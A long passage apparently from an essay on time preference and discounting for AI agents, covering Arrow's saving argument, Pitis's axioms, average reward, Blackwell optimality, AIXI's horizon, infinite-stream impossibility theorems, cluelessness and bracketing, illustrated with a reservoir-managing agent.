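The most practical argument for pure time preference is that, without it, the present generation might have to give up too much. Investment can turn a small sacrifice today into a large benefit for the many people who live later. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible assumptions, a society without time preference should save more than two-thirds of its income.

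A simple model shows how such a figure can arise. Suppose output is proportional to capital, which earns a constant return ρ. On the best path, ρ equals the discount rate δ + ηg, so consumption grows at (ρ−δ)/η a year. If society saves a fraction s of its output, capital grows at ρs. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

s = (ρ − δ)/(η·ρ)

Without time preference, the best saving rate is 1/η, which is 67% if η is 1.5, 50% if η is 2 and 33% if η is 3. With η = 1.5 and a return of 5%, a time preference of 2% would reduce the rate from 67% to 40%. As η falls to 1, the saving rate without time preference approaches 100%. Tannira and Bettencourt give a similar example of an agent with η = 1 that consumes a fraction 1−γ of its stock at each step. As γ approaches 1, the agent puts off almost all its consumption.

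These numbers suggest that extreme saving can be avoided without giving later welfare less weight. Later people in the model are much richer, and a higher η gives less weight to making them richer still. Greaves reports that some economists respond to Arrow by raising η, while others assume more technical progress, which also lowers the best saving rate.

Limiting how much people must sacrifice is also different from discounting. A post on the blog Healthcare Economist describes a small sacrifice that could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one in the distant future. People today sacrifice the same amount either way, so a limit on sacrifice gives no reason to prefer either option, but a discount rate can favour preventing the minor catastrophe.

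Time preference can also seriously harm later generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models in which production needs both capital and a resource that runs out. In these models, the best plan lets consumption fall towards zero in the long run if the rate of pure time preference is positive, but lets it grow indefinitely if the rate is zero. The economist Tjalling Koopmans sensibly concluded that we should check what an ethical principle leads to in plausible economies before treating it as settled.

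Some defenders of time preference appeal to special obligations instead. Most people think parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and Arrow thought that a generation may similarly favour itself and those close to it. Cowen and Parfit replied in a 1992 paper that equal value doesn't imply equal duty. A parent can have a special duty to a child without believing that the child's pain is worse than a stranger's.

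A discount based on dates is also a poor substitute for such obligations. It gives a stranger alive today more weight than a grandchild in 40 years, and it keeps reducing the weight of later people by the same percentage every year, even after any personal connection has disappeared. An agent that wanted to favour particular people could give their welfare extra weight directly.

### Koopmans's and Pitis's axioms

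In 1960 Koopmans tried to derive impatience from general conditions on how someone ranks endless sequences of outcomes. Roughly, small changes in the outcomes should make only small changes in a sequence's value, and the first outcome should affect the ranking in at least some cases. The ranking of later outcomes shouldn't depend on the first one. If two sequences begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier shouldn't change which sequence is better.

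Under a slightly stronger version of these conditions, the value of a sequence is the value of its first outcome plus β times the value of the rest, where β is below 1. If β were 1, a sequence that earned one point in every period would have infinite value, which the scale doesn't allow.

These conditions do very little to justify the discount rates people actually use. The economist Partha Dasgupta observed that any positive rate satisfies them, however small. Greaves gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, at which a death in a billion years would matter practically as much as one today. The conditions also rule out treating all periods equally, so someone who starts from impartiality between periods can reject one of them.

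Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, took a similar approach to agents that act under uncertainty. Pitis's agent ranks prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy, and its preferences must satisfy seven axioms:

- Four are standard conditions for maximising expected utility. For example, the agent can't strictly prefer each of two prospects to the other.
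- The agent is indifferent between policies that would lead to exactly the same behaviour from where it starts.
- It ranks plans the same way just before and just after taking an action.
- If it follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the value of doing so approaches the value of never switching as n grows. Pitis calls this horizon continuity.

From the first six, Pitis derives the formula

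U(s,aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a)·E[U(s′,Π)]

The left side is the value of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π, and s′ is the next state. Γ replaces the usual discount factor, but it can vary with the state and action, and it can exceed 1. The agent values plans on one scale before the action and another afterwards. Both scales rank plans the same way, including plans that involve chance, so one must be a stretched and shifted version of the other, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. Γ is the amount of stretching, and the first six axioms don't require it to be below 1.

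Suppose the discount factor Γ is 1.1 in the wet season and 0.8 in the dry season. The weight on later rewards then rises by 10% over the wet season, but over a full year it is multiplied by 0.88.

Horizon continuity requires the weights to shrink in the long run. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward violates this axiom. Suppose one policy earns 1 point a day and another earns 2. Following the first for a million days and then switching to the second gives a long-run average of 2, and so does switching after a billion days. Never switching gives an average of 1, so delaying the switch doesn't bring the average any closer to the value of never switching.

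Horizon continuity is the axiom that whatever happens late enough makes almost no difference, so accepting it comes close to assuming long-run discounting. It may be a reasonable requirement for an agent that has to compare endless futures, but it isn't independent evidence that late outcomes matter less. Someone who thinks every generation counts equally has no obvious reason to accept it.

Pitis also proved that an engineer can choose any fixed γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 and then find rewards that give a standard agent the same best policy. If U* is the value under the best policy, those rewards are

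R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γ·E[U*(s′)]

Even an agent with γ = 0 could plan well for the next century if each day's reward included the value of the state that day leaves behind. The discount factor alone therefore doesn't show how much later outcomes affect an agent's choices. But the match is only guaranteed for the best policy, so the standard agent may rank two worse policies in the wrong order. This matters if it never finds the best one.

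### Whose time preference counts

An agent acting for its own ends may prefer its rewards sooner. Greaves notes that most theorists consider this irrational even within a single life, but it mainly harms the agent. Ramsey may have applied different standards to private and public choices. In an after-dinner talk before his 1928 paper, he seemed happy to discount the distant future. In *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Dasgupta (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper was about the public one.

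An agent acting for someone else, its principal, has another reason to discount if the principal wants benefits sooner. A farmer who would rather have water this year than slightly more next year can reasonably ask the reservoir agent to respect that choice. But the farmer has no similar authority to discount the deaths of other people in a flood 50 years from now. Cowen and Parfit similarly argued that evidence that people discount their own later welfare doesn't show that governments should discount the welfare of future generations.

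Whether a government should share its citizens' time preference also depends on whom it serves. The economist Stephen Marglin thought a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens. Arthur Pigou, also an economist, thought it was a trustee for people not yet born as well. On Marglin's view, but not Pigou's, an AI agent managing a public dam could discount later generations as much as today's voters do.

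Even an agent that should follow its principal's time preference may have trouble measuring it. Tannira and Bettencourt show that slow growth in a reward can look the same as heavy discounting, because both make an agent less willing to wait. People close to subsistence may save almost nothing because they can't afford to consume less. Standard methods would assign them a very high discount rate, even if they care about their later welfare as much as anyone else. An agent that learned a poor farmer's preferences from such choices could neglect the farmer's old age.

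## Valuing an endless future without discounting

Setting the discount factor γ to 1 counts welfare the same whenever it occurs, and a policy's value is then the sum of all its rewards. This works if the rewards eventually stop. But if one policy for running a reservoir earns 1 point a day forever and another earns 2, both totals are infinite. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, note that infinite totals can't be compared, so the sum no longer ranks the policies. A total may also never settle, as when rewards alternate between +1 and −1 and the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever.

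### A button that pays more each day

An agent without a discount factor may have no best policy even when every policy's total reward is finite. Suppose a button works once and gives 1 − 1/n points if the agent presses it on day n. It gives 0.5 points on day 2, 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100. Pressing it a day later always gives more points, so no day is best, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

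Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use this example as a warning. The agent with a two-step window also delayed forever, but because it kept changing its plan. Here the agent's preferences are consistent, and the problem is that for every option there is a better one.

With discounting, waiting from day n to day n+1 is worthwhile only if

γ·n/(n+1) > (n−1)/n, or equivalently γ > 1 − 1/n²

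At γ = 0.99 the two sides are equal when n = 10, so days 10 and 11 tie as best. At γ = 0.9999, days 100 and 101 tie. The agent waits longer as γ approaches 1, and in the limit it never presses the button. An agent could instead accept any result within 0.01 of the maximum it can approach and press on day 100, but someone has to choose that 0.01 tolerance.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a similar example about work. An agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and it earns 1 point per day of holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it works for 100 and rests for 10,000. The first stretch of work grows with the lifetime, so an agent that plans for an endless life by taking this to the limit works forever and earns nothing. If it instead worked 1 day and rested 1, worked 2 and rested 4,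 worked 3 and rested 9, and so on, it would eventually spend almost all its time on holiday.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the agent's valuation is continuous, meaning that two futures that match for long enough must have nearly the same value. The button example violates this condition because pressing on day one million and never pressing look the same for 999,999 days, yet their values differ by almost 1. Lattimore and Hutter guarantee a best policy only if the expected value of everything still to come shrinks towards zero as time passes. Both conditions, like Pitis's horizon continuity, in effect assume that whatever happens late enough hardly matters.

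### Average reward

One alternative is to rank policies by their long-run average reward, or gain:

g = limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m as m grows

Judged by its average, a reservoir that earns 2 points a day beats one that earns 1. But any finite loss disappears from the average. An agent could flood the town every day for a thousand years, then run the dam perfectly, and have the same average as one that ran it perfectly from the start. In the button example, every policy has an average of zero, including never pressing the button.

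The average may also fail to exist. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives an example in which the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on. The average reward so far keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds.

Dewanto and Gallagher argue for average reward in problems where the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. A wasteful choice in any state then recurs forever and lowers the average, and nobody has to choose a discount factor γ. Seasonal changes in water level nearly meet this condition, but silting meets it only if the operators can remove all the silt. Hutter notes that the real world contains many irreversible events, such as losing an arm.

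### Overtaking and bias

Economists often use the *overtaking criterion*, under which one plan is at least as good as another if, from some date on, its running total is never lower. Suppose the operators can either keep earning 1 point a day, or close the dam for 100 days to rebuild it and then earn 2 points a day. Rebuilding catches up on day 200 and stays ahead after that, so it is better. An agent that uses this criterion also counts finite losses, since a plan that starts with an unnecessary flood never catches up with the same plan without one.

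But some plans never settle into an order. If one plan pays 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and another pays 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, the lead in total payoff changes every day. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* explains that a plan may therefore be unbeaten without beating all the others. With the button, each day overtakes the one before, so there is again no best day.

Reinforcement learning has a related measure called *bias*, which is roughly the total by which a policy's rewards exceed its own long-run average. Rebuilding has an average of 2 and a bias of −200, because the agent earns 2 points less than that average on each of 100 days. A faster method that took only 10 days would also have an average of 2 but a bias of −20, so the agent would choose it. Bias only breaks ties between policies with equal averages, so the slightest permanent improvement still outweighs any finite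 loss, as it does with overtaking.

### Blackwell optimality

A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is best for every γ from some critical value up to, but not including, 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions.

In the dam example, keeping the old dam has a discounted value of 1/(1−γ), and rebuilding has a discounted value of 2γ¹⁰⁰/(1−γ). These are equal when γ¹⁰⁰ = ½, which gives γ ≈ 0.993. The agent keeps the old dam below this threshold and rebuilds above it, so rebuilding is Blackwell optimal. If rebuilding took 10,000 days, the threshold would rise to about 0.99993, but rebuilding would still be Blackwell optimal.

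No single γ is therefore high enough for every problem. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the critical value is hard to find even for someone who knows exactly how the environment works, and that it varies between environments of the same type. In one of their grid navigation tasks, the critical value was about 0.83. Setting γ very close to 1 to be safe slows learning, and rounding errors can then hide the differences that Blackwell optimality depends on.

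The table shows how the criteria treat four choices.

| Criterion | Keep the dam or rebuild it | 1 point a day forever, with or without losing a million points first | One point on day 1 or on day 2 | The button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total | No comparison | No comparison | Tie | No best day |
| Average reward | Rebuild | Tie | Tie | All policies tie |
| Overtaking, or average and then bias | Rebuild | Without the loss | Tie | No best day |
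| Blackwell optimality | Rebuild | Without the loss | Day 1 | No best day |
| Discounting with γ = 0.99 | Keep | Without the loss | Day 1 | Day 10 or 11 |

Blackwell optimality favours a point on day 1 over a point on day 2 because 1 is greater than γ for every γ below 1. This preference for earlier rewards is very weak, since the agent would wait if the reward on day 2 were even slightly greater than 1.

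### How average and discounted value are related

Average reward and bias both appear in the discounted value when γ is close to 1. For a policy that starts in state s,

V(s) = g/(1−γ) + b(s) + e

where g is the average reward, b(s) is the bias, and e is an error that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by 1−γ therefore gives a number that approaches the average. For rebuilding the dam, this number is 0.73 at γ = 0.99, 1.81 at 0.999 and 1.98 at 0.9999, on its way to 2.

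Dewanto and Gallagher also show that a policy's average reward exactly equals 1−γ times its average discounted value, for any γ, when each state is weighted by the share of time the agent spends there in the long run. A designer who judged policies by this weighted average would rank them identically at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.999. The choice of γ matters when the agent gives special weight to the moment it is planning from.

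Hutter compared an agent's average reward so far with the discounted value of its future rewards as the agent gets older, rescaling that value so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1. For bounded rewards and discount weights that never increase with time, the two quantities have the same limit if both limits exist. But one limit can exist without the other. Suppose the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for three, 0 for four, with each run one step longer than the last. The average reward approaches one-half, but with a fixed discount factor γ, the future value keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 because the runs eventually become much longer than the effective horizon.

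Hutter recommends weights of about 1/k², where k is the number of steps since the agent was switched on. With the closely related weights 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at age k always falls within the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. It also stays time-consistent, because each date keeps the same weight. If the button is there from the start, the agent presses it on day 2 and gets 0.5. If the agent first finds the button at the age of 1,000 days, it waits until the 23rd day from then and gets 0.96.

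### AIXI's horizon

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every computable environment consistent with its observations, gives simpler environments more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. It is meant to describe ideal intelligence in general, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists a time horizon or discounting scheme among the things somebody must specify first. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls this the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

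The simplest option is to give the agent a fixed lifetime. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* suggests 2^(2¹⁶) steps, a number with almost 20,000 digits. AIXI would then wait until its last day to press the button, long after anyone could benefit. The same paper describes exponential discounting as "no real solution", because the designer then has to pick an effective horizon instead of a lifetime.

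*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* favors weighting step k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs k. The total weight is finite, but the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. A designer can still make the agent more short-sighted by making later rewards smaller.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a measure of machine intelligence based on the same ideas, rejects a fixed γ because, whatever value is chosen, some task needs a longer horizon. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The measure instead includes only environments in which the total reward is finite, so it needs no discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter consider this elegant but point out that a discount lets the designer directly adjust how far ahead the agent looks. The restriction also excludes the original problem case,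 a dam that earns 1 point a day forever.

### The impossibility theorems

Economists met the same problem when they tried to rank endless streams of welfare, with one number for each generation. They wanted a ranking with these properties:

- **Equal treatment:** swapping the welfare of two generations makes no difference.
- **Pareto:** a stream is better if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off.
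- **Completeness:** for any two streams, either one is better or they are equally good.
- **Continuity:** if streams that are all equally good get closer and closer to some stream, that stream is equally good too.
- **A numerical scale:** each stream gets a number, and better streams get higher numbers.

Peter Diamond showed in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) that no complete ranking of utility streams can combine equal treatment of generations, Pareto and continuity. This result holds if continuity is defined using the largest difference in utility for any one generation as the distance between two streams.

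A short argument shows why. Suppose generation 1 has a welfare of 1, and each fraction from 0 up to, but not including, 1 is the welfare of exactly one later generation. Lowering generation 1 alone to 0 makes the stream worse, by Pareto. Now return to the original stream and take the 1,000 generations with welfare 0, 0.001, 0.002, and so on up to 0.999. Lower generation 1 to 0 and raise each of these 1,000 by 0.001, so that the top one reaches 1. This only rearranges welfare, so the new stream is as good as the original. Yet every generation's welfare is within 0.001 of its level in the worse stream, and using more generations makes this gap as small as we like. By continuity, the worse stream must then be as good as the original, which is a contradiction.

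In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no numerical scale can satisfy both equal treatment and Pareto, even without continuity. They constructed a pair of streams for every real number between 0 and 1 and showed that each pair would need its own interval on the scale, but a line can't contain that many separate intervals. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extended the result to the overtaking criterion. These results are a problem for an agent that chooses by expected value, because it needs numbers to multiply by probabilities.

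Some rankings give up both continuity and the scale but keep the other three properties. They exist in theory, but *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) proved that they depend on a mathematical object that nobody can construct explicitly, so no programmer could write one down for an agent to use. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) showed that in any such ranking, almost all pairs of streams are equally good, in a technical sense of "almost all".

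Each practical criterion fails at least one desirable condition. Exponential discounting violates equal treatment but satisfies the others. Average reward violates Pareto, since one generation's loss doesn't change the average. Overtaking satisfies equal treatment and Pareto but lacks completeness, continuity and a scale. Completeness may be the least important of these conditions, since Greinecker and Nielsen show that incomplete rankings can still settle many comparisons.

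The theorems also cover every conceivable stream, but most agents face far fewer. If a reservoir has a finite number of states and its rules never change, an agent can compare any two fixed policies by their averages and, if the averages are equal, by their biases. The theorems are a serious obstacle to a universal formula like AIXI's, but they don't show that a dam operator has to discount later generations.

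### A finite but unknown future

If everyone knew there would be at most a thousand more generations, adding up their welfare would satisfy all five properties. The future will probably end, so the difficulty might seem to be an artefact of the mathematics.

An agent that knows it has 10,000 days left waits until the last one to press the button, so a known end date doesn't help much. Uncertainty about the date helps more. If the end is equally likely to come on any of the 10,000 days, the agent does best to press around day 100. If the button has a 1% chance of breaking each day, days 10 and 11 tie for the best day to press, as they did with γ = 0.99.

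An uncertain end date solves the general problem if rewards are bounded and the expected number of remaining steps is finite, because every expected total is then finite. A 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, for example, gives an expected future of about a thousand years. But the expected number of steps can be infinite even if the future is certain to end. If the yearly hazard is unknown and follows Sozou's exponential distribution with a mean of 1%, the chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + 0.01t). The expected number of years is then about 240 within the next thousand and 920 within the next million, and it grows without limit as the period lengthens. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that the future never ends makes the expected total infinite for any policy that would keep earning at least 1 point a year, unless the agent may disregard such a small probability. The agent can still compare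 running totals of expected reward, which put a policy that earns 2 points a year ahead of one that earns 1 from the first year onwards.

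## Whether unforeseeable effects can be left out

To compare running totals, an agent has to estimate what each policy leads to in every year, and nobody can foresee most of that. The agent could leave out whatever it can't foresee. This is also truncation, but the cutoff is set by the agent's knowledge rather than by a date. People often do this when they choose between two charities, considering the people each would help but not how the donation will change the 25th century. Philosophers have defended this habit by arguing that the omitted effects are small, that they cancel out, or that they give no reason to favour either choice.

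### Ripples on a pond

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that the effects of an act fade. At first the act makes a prominent difference to a small area. Later events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same anyway, so what remains of the act is a slight change spread over a wide area. Moore mostly presented this as something philosophers would need to establish before they could call any judgment of right and wrong even probable. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart was more confident, writing in 1973 that remote consequences soon approach zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond".

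Some effects fade over time. If operators hold extra water in a full reservoir, it goes over the spillway, and within days the level is what it would have been anyway. But Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that even trivial acts have other effects that don't fade.

In Greaves's example, someone walking home from work stops to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, so they slightly delay or speed up other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Everything this child does that the other child would not have done is then an effect of stopping to help. Many of these effects matter more than helping one person across a road, and the number of people whose identity depends on the decision grows with each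 generation.

James Lenman had made a similar point in 2000 about killings, abortions and decisions to have children, and Parfit had already extended it to acts with no obvious connection to who is born. The point also applies to the reservoir agent, because if today's release closes a riverside road for an hour, the town's future population will consist of different people.

### Whether the effects cancel

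Large unforeseen effects can't be expected to cancel out, even if each is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose an act has n unforeseen effects, each independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their total follows a random walk. Its average is zero, but its expected distance from zero is about √(2n/π), which grows with n. For 10,000 effects, that distance is about 80.

| Unforeseen effects | Expected size of their total | Chance that they outweigh a foreseen benefit of 1 | Chance that they outweigh a foreseen benefit of 100 |
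|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 46% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 49.6% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | 49.96% | 46% |

Most of the effects cancel, since a total of 80 is tiny compared with 10,000. But the remainder is still much larger than a foreseen benefit of 1, so the agent can infer almost nothing from that benefit about which act will turn out better. Greaves mentions that Cowen considered cancellation a good enough answer at least for "big" acts. Judging by the last column, this seems to hold only while the number of unforeseen effects stays fairly small, and that number seems to grow without any obvious limit.

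The assumption of independence probably favours the cancellation argument, because a person who does one good or bad act tends to do others like it, and effects in the same direction add up faster than random ones. Greaves concludes that nobody can be justified in being much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact have better consequences than another.

### Cancelling in expectation

An agent that maximises expected value only needs to know which act is better on average, given its evidence, not which one will actually turn out best. Greaves argues that unforeseen effects can cancel on average even though they don't cancel in fact.

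Suppose that helping the old lady might somehow lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Refraining might do so too, by an exactly parallel chain of accidents. Let p be the probability that helping leads to the dictator and refraining doesn't, let q be the probability of the reverse, and let L be the number of lives the dictator would cost. The expected cost of helping, compared with refraining, is

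(p − q)·L

If p = q, this is zero no matter how large L is. The same applies to every such pair of stories, so the expected difference between the two acts depends only on the foreseeable effects.

An effect counts as "foreseeable" here if the agent has overall reason to think it more likely after one act than after the other, even if it is very improbable either way. Also, p and q have to be exactly equal. If L is 100 million and p exceeds q by just one in a billion, helping causes an expected loss of 0.1 lives, which far outweighs the benefit of one safe road crossing.

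### The principle of indifference

Lenman objected that this argument needs a principle of indifference, which says that an agent should consider possibilities equally likely if the evidence favours none of them over the others. Without some such principle, an agent could set p at 90% of the total and q at 10% for no reason, and there would be nothing wrong with that.

The principle contradicts itself if an agent applies it to every way of dividing up the possibilities. Greaves gives the example of someone about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a probability of one half. If they are red, blue, green and so on through n colours, it gives red a probability of 1/n. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions.

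The same thing happens with continuous quantities, often with no clue about which division is the natural one. Suppose the operators know only that emptying the reservoir will take between 10 and 20 days. If they treat all times in that range as equally likely, the chance that it takes less than 15 days is one half. The same range can be described as a drainage rate of between 5% and 10% of capacity a day. If they treat all those rates as equally likely instead, the chance that it takes less than 15 days is two-thirds.

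Many philosophers have therefore abandoned the principle. Greaves replies that the paradoxes refute only its unrestricted form, and that everyone relies on some version of it. Someone who knows only that a coin will land heads or tails should surely give each a probability of one half. Statisticians who interpret medical trials often start by treating a range of possible results as equally likely, and a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following the doctor's advice. The second example is weaker, because some statisticians use methods that don't need starting probabilities, though Greaves disagrees with them about what experiments are for.

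Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state the correct restricted principle, but thinks it would clearly apply to the old lady's case. This seems right, because however finely someone divides up the stories about the dictator, each story in which helping leads to the dictator has a matching one in which not helping does. The problem of multiple partitions arises when the possibilities can be divided in several ways and don't pair up like this. Greaves calls cases like the old lady's *simple cluelessness* and regards them as harmless.

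### Complex cluelessness

The pairing fails when an agent has specific reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the same of the other act, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*.

The main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. The usual estimate of its effectiveness counts the deaths it prevents among children under five. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may have children later. Lower child mortality may also lead parents to have fewer children, by an amount that is hard to estimate. Even if the population grows, there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that would be good. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide less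 and citizens may demand less. Together, such effects could easily outweigh the benefit to the children the nets save.

The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the arguments that the world has too many people aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. Cancellation would require each side to have a probability of exactly one half, but inconclusive evidence on both sides doesn't oblige anyone to assign those probabilities.

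The reservoir agent could face the same problem. If it flushes out silt, the dam will protect the town for longer. That may save lives, or it may encourage thousands more people to build on land that an exceptional flood will eventually cover. Both effects are plausible, and they work in quite different ways.

Greaves points out that everyday choices, such as whether to take a job, have children or give up caffeine, have this structure too. Most people make these choices without much distress. Greaves leaves open whether donors who feel paralysed are overreacting or are troubled by something other than this structure.

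### Imprecise probabilities

An agent that has to estimate the chance that a larger population would be harmful could settle on 45%, but 35% or 60% would be just as defensible, and the choice may decide the result of its calculation. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that an agent should sometimes suspend judgment about which of two outcomes is more likely.

Philosophers often represent this state of mind with *imprecise probabilities*. The agent has a set of probability functions, each compatible with its evidence, instead of a single probability for each event. One act is better than another if its expected value is at least as high under every function in the set and higher under at least one. If each act has a higher expected value than the other under some functions, the acts are incomparable. Under the *maximality* rule, the agent may choose any act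 unless another available act is better.

Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal cluelessness*, applied this to a seemingly easy choice between two charities. *Summary*, an online digest of that paper, gives the cost of saving a child's life through the Against Malaria Foundation as about $5,000, and the average cost of granting a sick child's wish through the Make-A-Wish Foundation as about $7,500. Mogensen argues that an agent that takes its uncertainty about indirect effects seriously has no grounds for ranking the Against Malaria Foundation above the Make-A-Wish Foundation.

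*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with invented values for a donor choosing between charities. The outcome for future people is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. These values are the same whichever charity the donor chooses, but the choice may affect the chance that resources run out.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
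|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose a donation to Make-A-Wish leaves a 30% chance of running out, so its expected value is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. A donation to Against Malaria leaves a chance somewhere between 20% and 80%, so its expected value is somewhere between 30 and −60. Against Malaria is better if that chance is below 36% and worse if it is above. The two donations are therefore incomparable, and the donor may choose either.

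Mogensen concludes that no compelling decision theory supports the usual priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, if they also care about the long term and are honest about their uncertainty. This result is so hard to believe that one could take it as a reason to doubt maximality or very wide ranges of probability, though giving up wide ranges only for that reason would not supply the missing evidence about the long run.

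Greaves had earlier considered another reading, on which it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible. This may fit the discomfort of such choices better than maximality does. If both acts were simply permissible, the donor should feel no discomfort, like someone choosing between two identical bales of hay.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects imprecise probabilities altogether, arguing that they permit foolish sequences of choices. Suppose an agent puts the chance of an event anywhere between 10% and 80%. Someone offers it a bet that wins 15 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 10 if it does. The agent may refuse, because the bet has a negative expected value at 80%. It may then refuse a second bet that wins 15 points if the event happens and loses 10 if it doesn't, because that bet has a negative expected value at 10%. But accepting both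 bets would have guaranteed a gain of 5 points.

A defender can answer that the agent should compare whole plans, since refusing both bets is worse than accepting both under every probability in its set. But then an agent that has refused the first bet would have to accept the second because of an offer that is no longer open. It is still disputed whether that is reasonable, and the same question arises when agents bracket.

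### Two ways of bracketing

Many people think the donor should give to Against Malaria because it clearly does more for the two children, and nobody can tell what it does for anyone else. Kollin and colleagues call this reasoning *bracketing* and offer two precise versions. Both divide an act's consequences among beneficiaries, which may be people, short periods of people's lives, or regions of space and time.

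In *bottom-up* bracketing, the agent compares the two acts for each beneficiary separately, sets aside everyone for whom the acts are incomparable, and adds up the expected values for the rest. In *top-down* bracketing, the agent finds every group of beneficiaries whose total it can compare between the acts and which it can't enlarge without losing that ability. It prefers an act if that act is better for at least one of these groups and worse for none.

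In the charity example, the expected value for future people is 5 after a donation to Make-A-Wish and anywhere from −70 to 20 after one to Against Malaria. Because that range extends both above and below 5, both methods set future people aside and compare only the effects on the two children. Against Malaria scores 10 and Make-A-Wish scores 1, so the donor gives to Against Malaria. Kollin and colleagues start the range of chances at 30% instead of 20%. With that figure, Against Malaria could never be better for future people, and neither method would favour it over Make-A-Wish.

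The methods can also conflict. Suppose an agent has no idea how likely a drought is, so its set includes every probability from 0 to 1. It must choose between plans A and B, which affect three people. The numbers come from Kollin and colleagues; the names and the drought are illustrative.

| Person | Plan A, drought | Plan A, no drought | Plan B, drought | Plan B, no drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
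| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Cara | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 20 | 20 |

Ann is better off under plan A. Ben is better off under A only if the chance of a drought is above two-thirds, and Cara only if it is below one-third, so for each of them the plans are incomparable. An agent that brackets from the bottom up sets Ben and Cara aside and chooses A because it is better for Ann. But plan B produces a total of 20, compared with 11 under A, whether or not there is a drought, so choosing A violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that an act is better if it has a better total outcome in every state of the world.

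An agent that brackets from the top down can compare the totals for all three people, so it sets no one aside and chooses B. Top-down bracketing always agrees with the ordinary comparison of totals when that comparison gives an answer, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer it.

Top-down bracketing also has an odd result. If a fourth person, Dan, has the same numbers as Ann, the agent prefers plan A when it considers only Ann and Ben, and also when it considers only Cara and Dan. But when it considers all four, it prefers B, by 20 to 12. Kollin and colleagues accept this, because what happens to Ben and Cara together gives a strong reason for B that neither gives alone.

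### Preferences that go in a circle

A more serious objection is that both methods can rank options in a circle. Here are three options for Ann and Ben, again with a completely unknown chance of drought.

| Option | Ann | Ben, drought | Ben, no drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

For Ben, X and Y are incomparable, so the agent considers only Ann and prefers X to Y. It prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But Ben is better off with Z than with X in either case, by 8 or 10 points, which outweighs Ann's loss of 2, so the agent prefers Z to X. These preferences are circular because the agent leaves Ben out of two of the comparisons but not the third.

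Someone could exploit such an agent. Suppose it starts with X, and someone offers to swap X for X⁻, which is slightly worse for both people. If the agent refuses, it can swap X for Y, and if it refuses that too, it can swap X for Z. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take Z. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to Z, and since the agent would choose Y over Z, it would accept Y. Refusing the first offer would then lead to Y, and since the agent prefers X⁻ to Y, it accepts X⁻. It ends up with X⁻ when it could have kept X.

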